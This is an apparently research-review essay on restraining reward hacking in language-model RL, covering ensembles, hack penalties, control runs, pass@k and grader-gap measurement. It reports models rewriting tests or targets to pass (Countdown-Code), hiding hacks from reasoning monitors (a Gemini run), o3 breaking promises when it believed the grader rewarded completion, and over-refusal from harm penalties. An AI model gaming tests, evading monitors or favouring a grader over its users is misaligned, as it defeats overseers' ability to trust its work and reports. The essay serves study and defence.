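*Ensembles* address errors in a score rather than missing objectives. A developer trains several reward models to measure the same thing, hoping they will make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of this idea for training language models with RLHF. It compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. The table applies these rules to three invented answers, with a variance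 penalty of 0.5.

| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploits one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Exploits all five | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Averaging the five models' scores rewards an exploit if a single model overrates it by enough. The other two rules reject such an exploit because the models' scores differ, but none of the three rules can reject an exploit that all five models overrate.

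The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model supplying labels for much smaller proxies. Coste and colleagues also flipped 25% of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement among human labellers. The five reward models in each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data, differing only in their random seeds.

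The first experiment used *best-of-n sampling*, where a model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the two cautious rules led to no over-optimisation, but using the mean led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

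Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. With PPO and no KL penalty, the cautious rules only reduced it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A policy trained on a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, 20 times as strong, which greatly reduced performance. In these experiments, an ensemble was most useful because it made a weak KL penalty sufficient.

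This is good evidence that an ensemble helps with one kind of error, in which the proxies differ from the gold model by chance or because they are too small. Ensembles are best at averaging out such errors. The gold model both supplied the labels and scored the results, so any bias it had, such as higher scores for long answers, counted as true quality.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that aligning a policy to one reward model could fail to improve its score on another trained on the same data. Ensembles did better than single models. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, the kind Coste and colleagues used. Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because on some exploits every member made a similar mistake.

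A standard formula shows why more members can't fix this. If each of $k$ reward models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\Big)$$

Five models reduce the typical error to 45% of its original size if their errors are independent, but only to 77% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would reduce it only to 71%. Optimisation makes the remaining error larger than the formula implies, because it selects answers on which the shared error is large.

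Later work has mostly reduced the memory and computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaces separate reward models with one shared network that has several output layers, or *heads*. Three heads reached a similar gold score to three full models, although heads that share a network presumably also share more errors. *UMM-RM* (2025), in its review of the field, describes a comparison in which an ensemble of small add-on modules resisted hacking better than an ensemble of heads. According to the same review, newer designs that send each answer to a few specialised sub-networks generally make scoring slower.

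### Separating length from quality

A preference for longer answers is a typical shared error, because it comes from the human comparisons on which every reward model trains. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) addresses it by splitting the reward model's output between two heads, whose scores together predict which answer people prefer. Training encourages one head's score to correlate with length and the other's not to. The method then discards the length head and trains the policy on the other head's score alone.

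ODIN separates the influence of length on the score from that of quality, using two heads, so that the developer can discard the length head. A weighted sum of both heads would restore the original bias. The method depends on knowing in advance that length is the problem, and it can remove too much. If longer summaries cover more of the post, some of the length effect is quality, and a score uncorrelated with length will undervalue that coverage.

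### A penalty for detected hacking

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) sets up a task in which a second score could target the exploit itself. The model must combine a set of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It can edit two Python files, one for its solution and one containing the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, while the true reward is 1 only if the arithmetic is correct for the original problem. The model can therefore hack the proxy reward by rewriting the test so that it always passes, or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

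Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. The team then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. They kept every solution that passed the test, including hacks, which made up about 1.2% of the set. After this fine-tuning and further reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96% of its answers in the final evaluation, which did not use random sampling.

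The training reward in these runs already combined two objectives, the test result and a score for correct formatting. A rewritten test file in the right format satisfies both, so the formatting score gave no protection.

The team next subtracted a penalty $p$ whenever the model hacked:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{test passes, arithmetic correct} \\ 1 - p & \text{test passes, arithmetic wrong} \\ 0 & \text{test fails}\end{cases}$$

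With penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, hacking fell below 20%, and the true reward recovered and kept improving. Larger penalties worked better, and the benefit carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, the share of passing solutions that exploited the visible tests fell from 38% to 15% as the penalty increased. On a harder set of LeetCode problems, it fell from 14% to 3%.

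The smallest penalty worked even though a hack still earned 0.75 and an honest failure earned nothing. Under a penalty of $p$, an honest attempt earns more on average than a hack only when its chance of success is above $1 - p$, which is 75% for the smallest penalty and 25% for the largest. The best-trained model could solve about 78% of these problems, so honest attempts earned more on average than hacks. On problems that the model can rarely solve, hacking would probably remain the better strategy under the same penalties.

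GRPO adds another difficulty, because it compares answers within a group. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a failure scores 0, and a penalty of 0.5 reduces a hack's score from 1 to 0.5. In a group of eight with four correct answers, two hacks and two failures, the average reward is 0.625, so training makes the hacks less likely. In a group with four hacks and four failures, the average is 0.25, so training makes the hacks more likely. If all eight answers are hacks, the penalty has no effect, because they all score the same. A penalty should therefore work best if applied from the start of training, while honest successes are still common.

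Any such penalty needs a signal that a hack has occurred. Khalifa and colleagues define this signal with the true reward, but point out that every hack in Countdown-Code changes something in the files that the model should have left alone. A simple comparison of the files would therefore detect any hack. Few real tasks have a check that catches every hack. Even on HumanEval, the models mainly cheated by hard-coding answers to the visible tests, which a check for altered test files would miss.

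Instructions worked less well than penalties. Telling the model not to modify the test suppressed hacking quickly, but the true reward settled at about 40% with a mild instruction and fell to zero with a strict one. The best result came from removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data. With no change to the reward, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning and the true reward reached about 0.78. Someone must check each solution against the true objective to remove the hacks, but only once.

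### Prompted models with several goals

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether existing language models keep several goals in balance when told to. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simulated tasks of 100 steps each, and ran every task ten times with each model. At each step the model saw the history so far, including a separate score for every objective, and replied with one or two numbers.

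- In the *sustainability* task, it harvested a resource that regrows faster when more of it is left.
- In *single-objective homeostasis*, it kept one quantity near a target despite random changes.
- In *multi-objective homeostasis*, it did the same for two independent quantities.
- In the *diminishing returns* task, it divided up to ten units per step between two goals, each of which became less rewarding as its total grew.

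Both models mostly succeeded with a single target. With two, they often behaved sensibly for many steps and then pushed one quantity far beyond its target. In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini had to keep both quantities near 100, and one ended 10,978 above that. On the second-to-last step, the model added 325 units to a quantity that was already more than 10,000 too high. This earned 325 points for consumption but incurred a penalty of about 110,000.

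The failures in the diminishing returns task were just as severe. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku heavily favoured the first goal, which finished with a total of 1,076 against 154 for the second. Under the task's formula, it scored about 254 points for harvesting over the whole run, while an even split would have scored about 337. Its penalty for imbalance on the last step alone was 460. A hint in the prompt that balance was needed improved performance, but some runs still failed in the same way.

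In the sustainability task, Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much for the resource to regrow well, while GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum and then harvested too little, often repeating a short cycle of numbers.

BioBlue tests how two models respond to prompts. It does not train any model on several objectives, so it can't show whether such training prevents reward hacking. Because both models date from 2024, their failures are weak evidence about current models. Pihlakas and Kuriakose illustrate the failures with selected runs and don't report how often each occurred, though some runs went well from start to finish.

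The cause is uncertain too. One of the researchers' hypotheses is that developers train models on linear sums of rewards, under which it is often best to maximise one objective and neglect the rest. They suggest that training on concave rewards would help. Another hypothesis is that a model increasingly copies the pattern of its own recent actions. The extreme run fits this well, because the model's additions went 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and kept rising by five for most of the remaining run, which looks more like continuing a number sequence than maximising a reward. Testing the first hypothesis would require training matching models on linear and concave rewards and comparing them on these tasks.

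### What extra objectives cost

The lowest-score rule can reject good answers. If four reward models give an answer 3 points and the fifth mistakenly gives it 0, the answer loses to a mediocre one that scores 1 with all five. Coste and colleagues warn about this, but in their PPO runs the cautious rules matched or beat a single reward model at every KL penalty they tried. The main drawback in those runs was the extra computation, since all five models in a full ensemble have to score each answer.

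Conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness are harder to avoid. Suppose that a useful answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and an answer loses $w$ points if the harm scorer flags it. If the scorer flags that kind of answer with probability $q$, answering is worthwhile only when

$$q < \frac{1}{w}$$

With $w = 2$, the best policy refuses requests whose answers the scorer would flag more than half the time. With $w = 10$, it refuses those whose answers would be flagged more than 10% of the time. Many of those requests will be harmless and merely resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. A stronger weight on harm therefore improves safety partly through *over-refusal*, which gets worse when the harm scorer is less accurate.

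The trade-off doesn't appear in every comparison. The final *Safe RLHF* model improved on both helpfulness and harmlessness because its starting model had plenty of room to improve. If a reward model overrates caution, a model can also exploit it by refusing requests. Restraining reward hacking can then reduce over-refusal, as it did in Beigi and colleagues' experiments.

Learning can also slow down or stop, as it did when Ichihara and colleagues balanced two conflicting rewards equally. It is then hard to tell whether the second objective restrained exploitation or just impeded learning, unless the developer also measures the true objective.

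### Varied environments are a different thing

A developer can make training more diverse by scoring each answer on several objectives or by training on many kinds of task. Training on many kinds of task may encourage a more general form of reward hacking, although people sometimes expect both methods to prevent narrow optimisation.

A short calculation separates the two. Let $T(y)$ be 1 if an answer has some trait, such as padding, and 0 otherwise. A small natural policy-gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the share of answers with that trait by approximately

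$$\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(T, A) = \eta \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(T, A_i)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and the right-hand side applies if it is a weighted sum over several objectives. The derivation is the same as for the entropy rule. Suppose that 20% of summaries contain padding, which adds 0.5 to the coverage score and takes 0.2 off the coherence score. The covariances are 0.08 and −0.032, so padding spreads unless coherence has more than 2.5 times the weight of coverage. A second objective works against a trait only if the trait lowers its score, and only if it has enough weight.

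A trait can become more common during training without causing the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which applies a similar formula from evolutionary biology called the Price equation, trained a small simulated policy with GRPO on a reward that depended only on an action's quality. A second trait, which had no effect on the reward, became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and rarer when the correlation was negative. If no action displayed the trait, its frequency could not change.

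With many environments, the covariances add up across tasks, so a strategy that works everywhere gets support from more environments than a trick that works in only one. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) provides *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favours strategies that work across environments, such as *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts on that.

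Suppose that a developer has a fixed amount of computation, enough for 1,000 training updates. With one environment, the skills specific to it get all 1,000. With 100 environments, the skills specific to each get only 10, but a strategy that transfers perfectly still benefits from all 1,000. Specialised skills therefore take longer to catch up with the general strategy when there are more environments.

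An earlier toy model from the same line of research, *Physics of RL*, makes the race explicit. It classifies each attempt as reward-seeking or not, and gives each kind its own average reward, which improves with training. The expected reward in an environment is

$$p\,s_{\text{seek}} + (1-p)\,s_{\text{local}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of reward-seeking, $s_{\text{seek}}$ is the average reward of reward-seeking attempts and $s_{\text{local}}$ that of the others. If reward-seeking starts with an advantage and transfers between environments, while local skills hardly transfer, enough variety makes it dominate even when $p$ is initially tiny. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes.

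The prediction depends mostly on those assumptions, several of which the post describes as strong and unrealistic. In the discussion of *Physics of RL*, one commenter suggested that task-specific drives might be easier to learn than reasoning about reward, which would weaken the prediction. Another observed that arithmetic also works across environments. Variety favours general strategies of every kind, including many that the developer wants.

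Variety may also have a benefit that this model leaves out. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that parts of a network that optimise too hard for one set of conditions do badly when those conditions change. Changing the environment could therefore select against narrow exploits. The essay also disputes the common view that training on a mixture of objectives simply produces an optimiser of their weighted sum.

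Experiments have not settled whether ordinary training produces reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) taught models from different stages of reinforcement learning that their grader preferred one thing and another authority, such as the user, preferred something else, then checked whose preference the models followed. Apollo Research concludes that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking over the course of training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a replication on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, in which the effect did not appear. The two studies used different models and training runs, so both results could be right. Comparing stages of a run tests the effect of more training but provides little evidence about the effect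 of more environments.

Training on a narrow task does not prevent exploitation either. Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on a single arithmetic game. Afterwards, the model exploited tests on HumanEval at a rate of 38%, compared with 3% for the original model. The exploit was different from the one it had used in the game, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than how to rewrite one file.

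Adding objectives does not obviously counter reward-seeking. A model that infers what its grader rewards can do so for five scores as well as for one, so the strategy increases reward under any objectives the model can infer. An extra objective would discourage reward-seeking only if it scored such attempts lower than others that are equally good at the task. That requires a way to detect the strategy, and a model that reasons about its grader may learn to evade the detector too.

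## Testing whether a restraint worked

A restrained run may end with less measured hacking than an unrestrained one only because the policy learned less, or because it is hacking in ways that the measurement misses. A training team can test for both explanations with a few extra runs and a score that the policy never trains on. Outside readers can apply most of the same tests to a published result if it includes measurements from during training as well as from the end.

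### Choosing a true score

The true score should not share the proxy's errors. If the proxy overrates long answers, a second reward model trained on the same human comparisons probably will too, so for summaries it is better to have people compare pairs of similar length. For code, the score can come from tests that the policy can't access or edit. A team that uses the true score to choose coefficients or checkpoints should report its results on separate prompts, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually inflated by chance.

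In the main Countdown-Code experiments, Khalifa and colleagues kept the true reward out of training and used it only to measure hacking. A hacking rate needs a stated denominator. If 60 of 100 answers pass the test and only 45 of those are correct, the hacking rate is 15% of all answers or 25% of passing answers.

A narrower detector can miss an entire hacking strategy. One of Khalifa and colleagues' models, with 7 billion parameters, hacked almost entirely by rewriting the test file. Another, with 3 billion, never changed that file and instead changed the target number to one it could reach. A check for altered test files would have caught nearly all of the first model's hacks and none of the second's. Runs should also use the same sampling settings, because the larger model's hacking rate fell from 96% to 85% with ordinary random sampling.

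Some tasks reveal hacking without a detector. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tests models on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Models may behave differently on ordinary problems, where honest work can succeed, so the researchers also tested performance on the original tasks.

### What to record

At each checkpoint, the team should run the policy on the same fixed prompts and record:

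- the proxy reward before any bonus or penalty, since a KL penalty lowers the total even if the answers score the same
- the true score and the hacking rate
- KL divergence from the original model, even if the restraint uses a more recent reference
- entropy, with separate figures for passing and failing answers
- every objective separately, along with any weight or multiplier that changes during training
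- answer length and the share of answers in a valid format

Checkpoints need to be close together. Some of Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuned models learned to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and the true reward levelled off or fell as the hacking began. If a team saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, its first would come after these models had already learned to hack.

### Running the controls

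Pan and colleagues warn that the effect of a reward design is hard to separate from the effects of the training algorithm, the data and the sampling procedure. Each control run should therefore keep all of these the same, except for the one thing it is meant to change.

| Run | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Skill and hacking before training |
| No restraint | The result that the restraint has to improve on |
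| No restraint, lower learning rate | Whether slower learning helps as much |
| No restraint, early stopping | Whether less training helps as much |
| No restraint, loophole closed | How well the policy can do honestly |
| Restraint, loophole closed | What the restraint costs when there is nothing to hack |

The learning-rate control matters because a lower rate explained most of the apparent success of the entropy bonus in the Pythia summarisation runs. Early stopping needs no extra training, only a saved checkpoint from the unrestrained run, and it matched a KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' study. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B, and GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained with a KL penalty.

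A team can close the loophole only if it knows where the loophole is, so the last two controls suit test environments better than production runs. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda used a run without the loophole as the benchmark for honest performance. They also closed the loophole when testing the other models, so that a model that had learned only to cheat got no credit. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) applied its restraints in an environment that the model couldn't hack, and found that any effect on coding ability was within sampling error.

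Several seeds are necessary because hacking often depends on whether a policy happens to find the exploit. If half of all unrestrained runs find it and the restraint has no effect, three restrained runs will all miss it one time in eight, but ten will all miss it only about one time in 1,000. Wong and colleagues ran every experiment with ten seeds and reported the share of runs that hacked. This is more informative than the average hacking rate, which would be 40% if four runs hacked on every answer and six never did, even though no single run hacked at that rate.

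A run counted as hacking if answers that used the loophole outnumbered correct ones. It also counted as a failure if its accuracy fell below half the starting model's. Without the second rule, a restraint that reduced the policy's output to gibberish could appear to have worked.

### Comparing runs at equal progress

Hacking usually grows as training continues, so anything that slows learning will reduce hacking at a given training step. The invented figures in this table show how misleading a comparison at the same step can be.

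| Checkpoint | Gain in true score | Answers that hack |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained run, end | 20 points | 40% |
| Restrained run, end | 10 points | 15% |
| Unrestrained run, when it had gained 10 points | 10 points | 14% |

The restraint reduced hacking no more than stopping early would have. At the final checkpoints, the restrained run's hacking rate was less than half the unrestrained run's. But when the unrestrained run had learned as much as the restrained run ever did, its hacking rate was 14%, one point lower than the restrained run's. That difference is not evidence that the restraint did harm, because with 500 answers from each checkpoint, its standard error is about 2.2 points.

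If the restrained run had reached the same 10-point gain with 4% hacking, the restraint would have done something that early stopping could not. A higher true score than the unrestrained run reached at any checkpoint would also be a good result.

The simplest comparison is a plot of the hacking rate against the true score, with one curve for each run. If the true score rises and later falls, the fair comparison is with the unrestrained run at the point where it first reached the restrained run's score, since a sensible developer would have stopped there. An outside reader can make this comparison from published training curves, but not from a table of final scores.

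Matching on the true score can't show what a slow run would do later, so the team should also train the restrained policy for longer. Wong and colleagues extended some runs from 400 steps to 800 to test whether slower learning explained a fall in hacking.

Khalifa and colleagues' experiments show why the extra steps matter. They fine-tuned small models on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and then trained them with reinforcement learning. For Llama-3.2-3B, fewer hacks in the data only delayed hacking, and all three versions ended up hacking about 80% of the time. The difference lasted for Qwen2.5-3B, where the 5% version levelled off at a hacking rate of about 19% and the other two reached roughly 45% to 52%. Early in training, cleaner data would have seemed to help both models.

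For agents that take many actions per task, the runs being compared must also allow the same number of actions. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that the gap between proxy and real performance widens as agents get more steps.

### Patterns and what to check

No combination of curves identifies a cause by itself, but some combinations suggest where to look first.

| Proxy reward | True score | Other measurements | What it may mean | What to check next |
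|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Entropy down | Ordinary learning | Whether pass@k (explained below) is also falling |
| Up | Down | Entropy up | A rare exploit is spreading, or an entropy bonus is pushing the policy towards random text | Read the highest-scoring answers, then repeat the run without the bonus |
| Up | Down | Entropy down | The policy has settled on one exploit | Read several answers to the same prompt |
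| Up | Flat | Answers getting longer | Padding, or a true score too coarse to register improvement | Have people compare answers of equal length |
| Up | Down | One objective up, others down | One reward dominates the total | The scale of each reward and its correlation with the advantage |
| Flat | Flat | KL divergence near zero | The restraint is blocking learning | Weaken it and compare again at equal progress |
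| Flat | Flat | Entropy near zero | Every answer in a group scores the same, so GRPO has nothing to learn from | The share of groups with identical scores |
| Down | Down | Entropy rising fast | The entropy bonus is too strong, or training is unstable | Answer length, format and the bonus coefficient |
| Up | Flat or down | Detected hacks down | The policy is evading the detector | Have people label a random sample of answers |

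Reading answers is the quickest way to tell the two explanations in the second row apart. An exploit tends to recur in recognisable form across many high-scoring answers, while random text has no consistent trick and usually scores badly.

### Measuring useful diversity with pass@k

Advocates of entropy control often want a policy to keep several ways of solving a problem, and *pass@k* tests this more directly than entropy does. It is the probability that at least one of $k$ answers to a problem is correct. To estimate it, a team samples $n$ answers, counts the $c$ correct ones, and calculates

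$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and $k = 5$, there are 252 ways to pick five answers, and in 56 of them all five are wrong. Pass@5 is therefore $1 - 56/252 = 0.778$.

Suppose that one policy solves each of ten problems half the time, while another always solves five of them and never the other five. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With five attempts per problem, the second policy still scores 50%, but the first scores 97% because a later attempt often succeeds where an earlier one failed.

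Token entropy doesn't reliably show whether a policy has kept useful variety in its answers. It rises when a policy rewords the same wrong solution or adds stray tokens, neither of which raises pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@k doesn't penalise a policy for giving the same correct answer every time, which is reasonable when one answer is enough. A team that wants varied correct answers, such as several drug designs, also needs to count distinct solutions.

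Pass@k measures success, so it can't show how much a model is hacking. In the example with ten samples, the eight incorrect answers could all be honest mistakes or all be exploits, and pass@5 would be 0.778 either way. If all eight were exploits and the team graded the answers with a proxy that accepted them, pass@5 would be 1. A restraint could therefore improve pass@k without changing the hacking rate, so results should include both.

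### When a penalty removes only the evidence

A policy penalised for detected hacking can increase its reward by either stopping hacking or evading detection. Suppose 40% of answers are hacks throughout training, but the share of hacks the detector catches falls from 90% to 30%. The measured hacking rate would fall from 36% to 12%, even though the true rate had not changed.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% rarer, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a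 passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 by the end, about 46 of them silent. The number of silent hacks had roughly quadrupled, but someone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

This was a single small run, separate from the training of any production model. But Google had a control, a comparable run without the visibility of the model's reasoning that had caused the problem. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the explanation that pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning hacking in the first run.

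A policy can also disguise its answers, so keeping the penalty away from the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, without any written reasoning, on programming problems with the same `run_tests()` loophole that Zhao and colleagues used. A larger model judged the answers, and training penalised those it flagged. The trained model still learned to hack in most runs. The share of hacks followed by an explanation of the code rose from 5% without the judge to 29% with it, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Both features were more common in hacks that the judge missed, although the correlations were very weak.

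Measuring a detector's accuracy before training is not enough to tell how well it will restrain hacking. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time restrained hacking at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy, presumably because random errors have no pattern to exploit. A team should keep at least one detector out of training. It should also have people label a random sample of answers from the end of each run, without knowing which run each answer came from, and check how many of the confirmed hacks the training detector caught.

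### Checking whether good behaviour depends on the grader

Even a policy that passes all these tests may be reward-seeking, and could act differently when it believes nobody is checking or the grader wants something else. Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model can hack out of narrow habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about rewards. A reward-seeker may never hack if it believes the grader rewards honest work.

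Asking a model whom it wants to please is unreliable because it may recognise the question as a test. Reading its reasoning also misses some cases of reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that, in evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%.

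The team instead changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which described a grader that rewards behaviour $f$ and a developer that wants the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies do $f$:

$$\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{developer wants } f)$$

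A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preference over the users'. The documents must give the grader and users opposite preferences, because if they described only the grader's, a model might adopt it after inferring that users shared it.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then complete a task that required it. A late checkpoint of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 points. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, a gap of 16 points. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

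The same trend appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader rather than users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Its preferences among those three changed much less. The increase was weak or uncertain in some evaluations, and all the checkpoints came from one training run without safety training.

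Training that produced reward hacking also widened the average gap on one style choice, from 33 to 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to edit its tests and from 2 to 15 points in a similar version of Kimi K2.5. This suggests that a restraint that prevents hacking might also limit reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues did not compare runs with and without a restraint.

A team could compare restrained and unrestrained checkpoints with equal true scores by measuring the gap in each. This takes at least two fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, although the o3 study used 36 to cover every combination of style and authority. A small gap would be hard to interpret by itself because the documents may have failed to change the model's beliefs. In a validation test on a model trained to please users, the method also wrongly showed a slight preference for the grader on three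 of four evaluations. A small gap in the restrained policy is therefore much better evidence that the restraint worked if the same documents produce a large gap in the unrestrained one.
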